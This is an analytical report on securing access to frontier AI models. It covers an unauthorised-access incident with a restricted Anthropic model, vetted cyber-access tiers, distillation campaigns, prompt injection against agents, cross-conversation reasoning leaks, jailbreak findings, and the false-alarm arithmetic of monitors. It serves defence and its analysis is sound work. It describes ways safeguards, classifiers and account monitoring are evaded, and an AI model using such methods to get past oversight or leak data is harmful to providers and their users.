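Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces more of the article. The unnamed person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. A data breach at the AI training startup Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of earlier models, and the group used that format to guess Mythos's location. The person said the group built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. The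 person also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the explanation of how it got in and the assurance that it did nothing harmful come from a participant.

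By 28 April, Anthropic had reported that it had revoked the intruders' access and had no other access control concerns, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. The bulletin, citing public reporting, puts the number of intruders at three, but it does not describe how Anthropic shut them out. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, so the access lasted between two and three weeks.

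### Which control failed

Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), blamed a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared credentials, and called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". The predictable addresses probably mattered least. They let the group guess where to look, but a correct guess should have produced only an error message.

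If Bloomberg's report is right, the main failure was in authorisation, the check on what a signed-in person may use. The contractor had a genuine account for evaluation work, and the system apparently let that account use Mythos too. Applying least privilege by approving each account only for particular models would have stopped the group on the first day.

That check would not have stopped a contractor who was approved for Mythos from letting friends in. Keys that nobody can copy and limits on where requests may come from would have made sharing harder. A filter for malicious requests is unlikely to flag a simple website, but Anthropic could have shortened the incident by comparing the accounts using Mythos with a list of approved users. With only about 50 partner organisations, it could have managed this daily.

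More careful selection of Glasswing partners probably wouldn't have kept the group out, because it reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluated models. A developer's list of who can reach a restricted model therefore has to include its suppliers and testers as well as the partners it announces.

### Controls on partners' accounts

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, uses most of the controls that were missing or too weak in the Mythos case. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and two months later began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

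**Verified identity.** Individual applicants have to prove who they are. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check on the business, after which the organisation's administrators choose which staff get access. The developer therefore relies on the partner to keep that list up to date. OpenAI's own checks have failed at least once, because of a technical error in its verification process. After correcting the error, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

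Individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, a device that signs a fresh challenge from OpenAI's server using a private key that never leaves it. A shared password is therefore not enough. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager instead. However, a contractor can still share access by signing in and handing over the laptop.

OpenAI's onboarding guide for organisations requires single sign-on for the most sensitive tier. Staff sign in through their employer's login system, so the protection is limited by that system's security. The guide does not mention physical keys.

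**Limits on network and purpose.** A program cannot tap a security key, so it uses an API key, which anyone can copy. OpenAI ties each API key to one project. By default, it also restricts its most capable cybersecurity model to requests from approved network addresses. A copied key would fail on a forum member's home computer unless that person could connect through the partner's network.

Customers may use Daybreak only for their own authorised security work. Access with reduced safeguards is off by default, and an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects. This prevents an ordinary customer-service application from using it by accident, but an approved user with bad intentions could still use it against an unauthorised target.

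An unreleased model needs a login even if its address is secret. Developers sometimes use an unlisted address so that fewer people come across the model. But addresses turn up in browser histories, configuration files and other companies' data breaches, and the developer can't revoke one person's access without changing the address for everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that security should depend on keys, which are easy to change, rather than on a secret design.

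A developer can't always read logs of how its model is used. Some customers ask for zero data retention, which means the developer keeps none of their prompts. Others reach the model through a cloud company, so the developer sees less of who is asking and why. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its stock market filing that customer verification varies by access channel, which could make malicious users harder to stop.

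A useful log records the person, device, network, project and model for each request. These details could have exposed the Mythos group even though its prompts were harmless.

**Fast revocation.** Changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to apply. The Mythos group had access for at least two weeks, so noticing a problem quickly is likely to matter far more than closing an account quickly. A developer should also be able to suspend one person at a partner bank without cutting off the whole bank, or it may hesitate to act on a weak suspicion. If access expired unless the partner renewed it, many forgotten accounts would close automatically. Revoking access cannot take back anything the model has already written, including a working attack.

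The contract covers some of what these controls miss. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. The customer must also pay OpenAI's costs, without limit, if a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the terms. This gives a bank a strong reason to supervise its contractors, but it does nothing about misuse the bank hasn't noticed.

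### Tiers for security researchers

A developer does not have to give every approved partner the same model. The table shows how OpenAI divided access in November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
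| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on stronger general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval for this model | OpenAI's most capable model for finding and exploiting flaws |

The difference between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from, completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2 per cent with Blue access. Blue switches off the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most such requests. A stolen Blue account would therefore be much less useful for advanced attacks than a stolen Red one, which supports OpenAI's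 decision to let individuals apply only for Blue.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated its cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The model requires separate approval, so an account approved for one restricted model does not automatically get access to the next. Anthropic apparently lacked this kind of check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do.

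Security companies can also build the models into services for their own clients, under a separate partner programme. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, only the approved company has direct access to the model. This limits who has direct access, but it makes the company's product a possible confused deputy. A client who could never get Red approval might get the product to attack a system they have no right to test. The security company has to check for this, because it knows its clients and OpenAI may not.

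Glasswing also gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. It started with a list of organisations, whereas OpenAI's programme accepted applications from individuals from the start.

Some limited releases are brief. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to vetted Daybreak organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to paying customers who had expected it at once. By November, Astra was among the general models with standard safeguards. A developer under such pressure may have only weeks to learn from its partners, so it needs logs and a way to revoke access in place on the first day.

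### Outside evaluators and governments

Evaluators often need more access than partners do, because they look for problems the developer has missed. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

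METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may then describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

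Giving these outsiders so much access may well be safer per person than giving a contractor a login, because Anthropic knows all six people and supplies their laptops, so it can apply its own controls to those machines. In the Mythos case, Anthropic said the reported access took place in a vendor's environment. METR's own break-in in March also began on a machine one of its researchers had set up. An evaluator's sandbox needs similar care when the tests run elsewhere.

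Six evaluators can examine only a small part of a large company's work. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models improve. More evaluators would improve oversight but also add accounts that someone could misuse. If they all work on company machines, the extra risk seems worth accepting, because outsiders have few other ways to check what a developer says about itself.

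Governments may be testers, customers or both. By late April, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reportedly had access to Mythos Preview, and the Treasury was reportedly seeking it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). A testing body's access can end when its pre-release tests do, but an agency that uses the model in its daily work needs continuing access, often for contractors as well.

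OpenAI has separate terms for government cybersecurity work. Contractors may use access under these terms only to support the approved government work, not for their own companies' security or products. Agencies do not have to agree to cover OpenAI's costs if they legally cannot. A developer may find it hard to suspend access for an agency that regulates it or buys from it, so the two should agree beforehand on who can stop access and for what reasons.

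### Whether defenders should get early access

Differential access means giving defenders powerful tools before the general public gets them. Its supporters argue that attackers will get similar abilities anyway, by using open models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a model or building their own. Withholding a model from everyone would then leave software flaws in place for attackers to find later. A head start gives the people who maintain the software time to fix them.

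Some evidence suggests that the head start is useful. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Repairs to Firefox protect everyone who installs the update, so it makes sense to favour partners whose software many people depend on.

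The objection to limited release is that each new partner adds people who could leak access. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and said a leak "was bound to happen". He also inferred that China must already have gained access, but a leak to a forum is weak evidence of that.

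Simple arithmetic supports Lindner's main point. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent with 200 people and about 86 per cent with 2,000. The true rate is unknown, and strict controls would lower it, but a developer with thousands of outside users should plan for a leak. The harm depends on what the leaked account can do and how long it keeps working, and the developer can limit both.

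Restrictions also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed. Small organisations are likely to be affected most, since they may lack the staff to qualify for Red or use it safely.

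A developer can help some organizations without giving them accounts, by running the model itself and sending them the results. OpenAI is already using some of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free. This works well for public code, which OpenAI can download. A hospital or water company would have to let the developer examine its private systems, which requires the same kind of trust in an outsider that the developer was trying to avoid.

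## Global deployment to the public

Suppose the company with 1,000 employees opens its model to everyone, and people start ten million sessions a day. The company knew who its 40 partners were, and each partner could usually work out which employee had done what. It knows most of its new customers only by an email address and a payment card. Some of them mean harm, and a request may come from someone other than the account's owner.

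Banning a hostile customer may achieve little, because the customer can easily open another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its clients' requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one replaced it. Stricter sign-up checks help, but criminals also use software to get past them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that automated solving sign-up puzzles, reading confirmation emails and passing identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces.

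Attackers can also automate their search for weaknesses. An AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Even a safeguard that stopped 99.9 per cent of the techniques would have let about 12 through.

### Misuse of the model

One group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used Claude to build and run its attacks. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

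Classifiers are the main control against this. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a powerful public model it launched in June 2026, into four groups:

| Kind of request | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block it, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
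| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow it, although some mistaken blocks occur |

A hired security tester and an attacker may make the same request, and a public service usually can't tell which of them has permission. Vetted access programmes serve the tester better. Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, so a request has to look clearly safe to avoid being flagged. IT Pro reports that, at launch, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch. On a service with ten million sessions a day, the switch could still affect close to 500,000 of them.

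Classifiers miss harm that no single conversation reveals. In April 2026, a China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and the deception was in what the studio had told its customers. A provider could detect the deception only by looking at the studio's accounts together.

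### Prompt injection against users' agents

An agent on a public service may read its user's email and documents, including some written by strangers. Smith and Ingram cite a 2025 report of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data through the documents Copilot consulted to answer questions.

Criminals have since used prompt injection to steal credentials. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test sandbox, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several AI services. In about four days, the group tried similar attacks on roughly 30 AI companies. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

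The best defences are the same ones that protect a developer's machine, namely keeping long-lived keys out of the agent's reach and limiting where it can send data. The provider has to turn them on by default, because most of the public will never configure a sandbox. Filters for planted instructions are less reliable here, since attackers can open an account and test their attacks on the same product their victims use.

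### Leakage between customers

Customers of a hosted service share its machines and models, so the provider has to keep their data separate. A flaw that became public in 2026 shows how this separation can fail even when the encryption works. Some AI services give a customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that this way the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning.

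The services could decrypt these blocks but did not always check that a block belonged to the conversation it arrived in. Someone could therefore copy a block into a new conversation and ask the model to write out its contents. Outside researchers got a similar result by giving a stronger model's block to a weaker model from the same provider. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and could not repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

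OpenAI also closed off a way for anyone who had obtained another user's encrypted reasoning to recover its contents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Its fixes strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and model families. The operators of the July campaign did not gain direct access to stored conversations.

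Companies that build products for many clients need the same separation. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and letting each job access only one customer's data at a time would limit such a theft.

### Stolen keys

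An API key shows only that the sender has a copy of it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only other people's API keys for AI services. The hacktivist found the keys in publicly available software containers and switched between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. One break-in exposed about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

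Other criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for secrets that programmers had left inside. They also stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks, roughly as long as the METR attacker had a key. A stolen key's owner pays for its use, and the attacks appear under the owner's name.

Companies should keep API keys out of the apps they give customers and route the apps' requests through their own servers. Spending caps and restricting keys to approved network addresses also limit what someone can do with a stolen key. The provider can compare each key's current use with its past use. If a shop's customer-service key starts being used to look for flaws in government websites, the provider should suspend the key and contact the shop, which is probably a victim.

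Buying discounted model access from an unknown seller is also risky. One group claimed to sell cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole the customers' real Claude credentials for resale.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival who does it without permission can reproduce some of the model's abilities at much lower cost, without obtaining the weights. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but can't prevent distillation, because the service sells answers. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

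In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused other companies, including Alibaba, to which it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool.

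The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and China's government rejects the accusations. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to take seriously, but the accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and the US government. The evidence for large-scale collection is stronger than the evidence of how much any model gained from it.

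Anthropic mainly protects Claude's reasoning, which is more valuable for training than the final answer. It provides summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the new methods reduce by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of data collected.

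That estimate is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company does not know how long the defences will last. The defences also affect ordinary customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software, and that a legitimate customer may now pay for a request that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

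A company can also avoid all these controls by buying transcripts from somebody else. SenseTime's training data included conversations that intermediaries had recorded and sold, according to Anthropic. Checks on SenseTime's own accounts would not have revealed those purchases.

The law may not help much either. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that trade-secret protection requires a company to keep the information secret, while anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. It thinks a case involving full hidden reasoning would be different, and Anthropic and OpenAI now describe attempts to extract that reasoning.

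### Why most alerts are false

With so many customers, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Let *m* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious sessions that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of innocent sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is then:

*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the company's ten million daily sessions is malicious. The monitor detects 95 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day, the 100 malicious sessions produce 95 true alerts, and the 9,999,900 innocent ones produce about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are true.

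If each alert took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 210 people working eight-hour days. With 1,000 sessions a day, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm a day, which one person could check in ten minutes. The share of true alerts would be just as low, but a team that tested the monitor only with partners could easily overlook the problem.

A monitor that caught every malicious session would add only five true alerts a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove about 9,000 false alerts a day, but only about 9 per cent of the remaining alerts would be true.

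A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is realistic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the rate for its distillation safeguards below that. This is impressive for a classifier, but at ten million sessions a day, a rate just below 0.1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 false positives daily.

### Staged checks and evidence about accounts

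Providers can reduce the load by checking in stages, with a fast classifier examining everything and a slower, more accurate one examining only what the first has flagged. Suppose the second check confirms 90 per cent of the company's true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are now true and a team of four could review them all. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, because a second one that misclassifies the same harmless requests will confirm the first one's errors.

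Evidence about accounts can help even more. If the ten million sessions came from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and false alarms were random, fewer than one innocent account a day would have three or more flagged sessions. In practice, false alarms cluster in particular accounts, because a security engineer may ask alarming questions all day for good reasons. Repeated alerts are therefore a reason to review an account before deciding whether to ban it.

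Attackers respond by spreading their requests across many accounts, so that no single account has to send many. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

The provider has to link related accounts. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts. One request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic tries to trace a network of accounts to the organisation behind it, so that it can act against all the accounts together.

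The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A single alert might justify routing one request to a weaker model. Signs of resale might justify an identity check, and a confirmed campaign might justify a ban. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make stolen data less useful, but an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing it and so could not complain or appeal. An open refusal is fairer when many suspicions turn out to be wrong.

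### Privacy limits on monitoring

Providers need records to connect accounts, but many customers have good reasons not to want any kept. A law firm's prompts, for example, may contain clients' secrets. However, some malicious users choose zero data retention because it hides them. Anthropic found that researchers linked to adversarial states used both zero data retention and resellers for work that could have both civilian and weapons uses.

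According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable. This leaves time to investigate a pattern that emerges over several weeks, but also creates a large store of private conversations that a thief or careless employee could expose.

Automated checks that run when a request arrives don't need a lasting copy of it. The provider could then keep the text only of flagged sessions, plus limited information about the rest, such as times and network addresses. At ten million sessions a day, the first monitor in the example would still flag about 10,000 innocent conversations daily, and the provider would keep their text. Information about requests can also be revealing without the text. Anthropic used it to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Providers should restrict who can search these records and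 log every search.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

All these controls depend on requests passing through the provider. If a developer publishes the weights, whoever runs a copy takes over both access control and monitoring.

| What has to happen | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may use the model | The provider decides | Each operator decides for its own copy |
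| Noticing misuse | The provider can monitor use, within its privacy promises | Each operator can monitor its own copy, or choose not to |
| Correcting a flaw | The provider can change the service for everyone | Each operator has to install the correction |
| Withdrawing the model | The provider can cut off access | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Protecting users' data | Users have to trust the provider | An operator can keep the data on its own machines |

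Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, according to an update to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* explains that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. If the weights had been published, neither the company nor the government could have withdrawn them.

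The provider's power also worries customers who depend on a hosted model. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep working when a provider changes its terms, and can keep its patients' records in the building. But it must also do the provider's job, including controlling logins and installing software fixes, and many owners of Ray clusters did neither.

Misuse of open-weight models is also becoming more dangerous. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and ask whether the model would still be acceptable to release without them.

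When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer depends on that company to apply protections. After the July campaign, OpenAI was still working to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own products.

### Regional rules and the location of data

A public service also has to treat customers differently depending on where they are. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A network address is weak evidence of location. Most of the accounts in the Moonshot campaign, for example, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. To enforce the rule for subsidiaries, Anthropic has to find out who owns a customer, which a network address doesn't show. It can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

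Data laws affect where the provider puts its servers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, though it does not require companies to keep the data in Europe. It also requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Russia requires companies to store its citizens' data on servers inside the country.

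A provider that promises to process data locally needs computers, encryption keys and logs in each region. It also needs a copy of the weights there, which creates another place from which they can be stolen. Monitoring becomes harder because an attacker can divide a campaign between regions so that no local team sees much of it. The provider can run its classifiers in each region and share only limited signals, such as a scrambled version of a payment card number. Even these signals are usually personal data under EU law, so the restrictions still apply.

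Promises about where data stays also fail if an intermediary forwards it. Anthropic, an American company, says the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the requests contained valid passwords for a government database.

### Safeguards in late 2026

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These techniques override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The UK government said the time its testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Protection still varied between companies.

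Stronger safeguards have appeared since. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though this does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the model, but mistaken blocks were less common than when Fable 5 launched. Its draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

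OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that AISI had tested an earlier version without the public model's barriers to cyberattacks. OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards, and that users must undergo an additional security review to get wider access. AISI's results therefore show what an attacker might gain by defeating those safeguards, but not how hard it would be to defeat them.

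It is unclear how much outside testing will continue. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI's later work on Astra shows that access did not end altogether.

Attackers also choose between models. Of the misuse cases Anthropic described in September, only one, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The others involved older or smaller models. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If a provider protects only its newest model, attackers may switch to an older one that is still good enough for their purpose.

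## How controls should change from one stage to the next

A system can pass through all four stages in less than a year. Suppose an online retailer with 2 million customers wants an AI agent to answer support requests. One engineer builds a prototype on a laptop, and four colleagues then help finish it on shared machines. The retailer gives the agent to 220 people who deal with customers, 180 on its own staff and 40 at an outside call centre. Finally, it lets all its customers talk to the agent directly.

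The finished agent looks up orders, reads past conversations and issues refunds. Its code may change little after the second stage, but each new setting undermines another of the four premises behind the trusted-developer assumption.

### One support agent at four stages

On the laptop, the engineer tests the prototype with invented requests and orders. Nobody else can connect to the prototype, the engineer is allowed to use everything it can reach, and a mistake wastes an afternoon at most. However, the engineer may not intend every command that runs, because the coding agent and installed packages written by strangers can run commands too. A sandbox with no long-lived keys and few outgoing connections deals with most of this danger, and the engineer needs no approval to try an idea.

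Once the work moves to a shared cluster and build system, colleagues, automated jobs, contractors who propose changes, and anyone who steals an engineer's account can also affect the tool. Each person and job now needs a separate identity, and a second person should review changes. That review has to cover the agent's standing instructions and settings as well as code. OWASP lists these instructions and settings among the things to protect, and recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying them.

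The engineers will soon want real conversations, because invented ones rarely show where an agent fails. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends keeping such data only in approved environments. It also recommends tracking which models have been trained on sensitive data, and deciding whether to restrict those models to people already allowed to see that data. If the retailer fine-tunes its model on private conversations, such a restriction could rule out giving the model to the call centre or to customers.

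The 220 support workers aren't authorized to use everything the agent can reach. A call-centre worker might handle customers in one region, while the agent can open any record. If the agent fetches records with its own broad credential, a curious or bribed worker can ask it for a famous customer's address. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. It should instead have only the permissions of the person asking, and a program outside the model should check those permissions on every request.

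The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes how a support agent can fail without that check. In its example, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to the agent and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and uses sensitive account functions, because the agent still relies on the old approval. Poor separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

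Customers can also influence the retailer's agent at this stage, even though none of them has a login, because the agent reads their messages. Any of 2 million people could plant instructions in a message. The retailer should therefore plan for attacks from the public as soon as support workers start using the agent, and have a worker approve each refund.

Once customers can use the agent directly, it can harm people outside the company, and the retailer often can't undo that harm. Support workers used to read each answer before sending it, but now the agent can immediately send a customer a false promise or someone else's address. Each session should have access only to that customer's record, and a person should approve large refunds. The retailer also needs a limit on total refunds, because an attacker with 1,000 accounts could collect a small refund on each.

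| | Local development | Shared development | Staged deployment | Global deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has an account | 1 engineer | 5 engineers | 220 staff and partner users | 2 million customers |
| Premise that fails | The developer intends every command | Only the developer can reach the tool | The user may already use everything the tool can reach | Harm stays local and the developer can undo it |
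| New adversary | The author of a malicious package or file | A thief with an engineer's account, or an outsider who proposes a malicious change | A dishonest worker, a thief with a worker's account, or a customer who plants instructions | Anyone who opens an account, or thousands of accounts |
| Access control | No long-lived keys in the sandbox | A separate identity for each person and job, and review by a second person | Individual logins, with the agent limited to the permissions of the person asking | One customer's record per session, and a person's approval for large refunds |
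| Monitoring | A local record of the agent's commands | Logs in storage that jobs cannot edit | Alerts for unusual lookups, and a daily check of active accounts against the approved list | Automated checks in stages, links between related accounts, and a running total of refunds |
| Isolation | A sandbox with few outgoing connections | Separate runners for untrusted changes, and a restricted area for real conversations | No open internet access, and a barrier between support and billing systems | Separation between customers' data, and a switch that turns off refunds alone |

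Each column adds to the controls in the columns before it, because the five engineers keep working on the agent after its release. An attacker who controls one of their laptops may be able to change a product that 2 million people use.

### Why one account must not reach much

Suppose each account has a 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise among *n* accounts is:

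1 − 0.99^*n*

This probability is about 5 per cent for the five engineers, 89 per cent for the 220 workers, and a near certainty for the 2 million customers. The harm depends on what each account can reach. The table compares accounts that can all open the retailer's 2 million customer records with accounts that have limits. Under those limits, an engineer can open 500 records, a support worker can open 300 before someone notices, and a customer can open one.

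| Accounts | Chance of at least one compromise | Average number of compromised accounts | Average number of records exposed without limits | Average number of records exposed with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 98,000 | 25 |
| 220 | 89% | 2.2 | 1.8 million | 660 |
| 2 million | Near certainty | 20,000 | 2 million | 20,000 |

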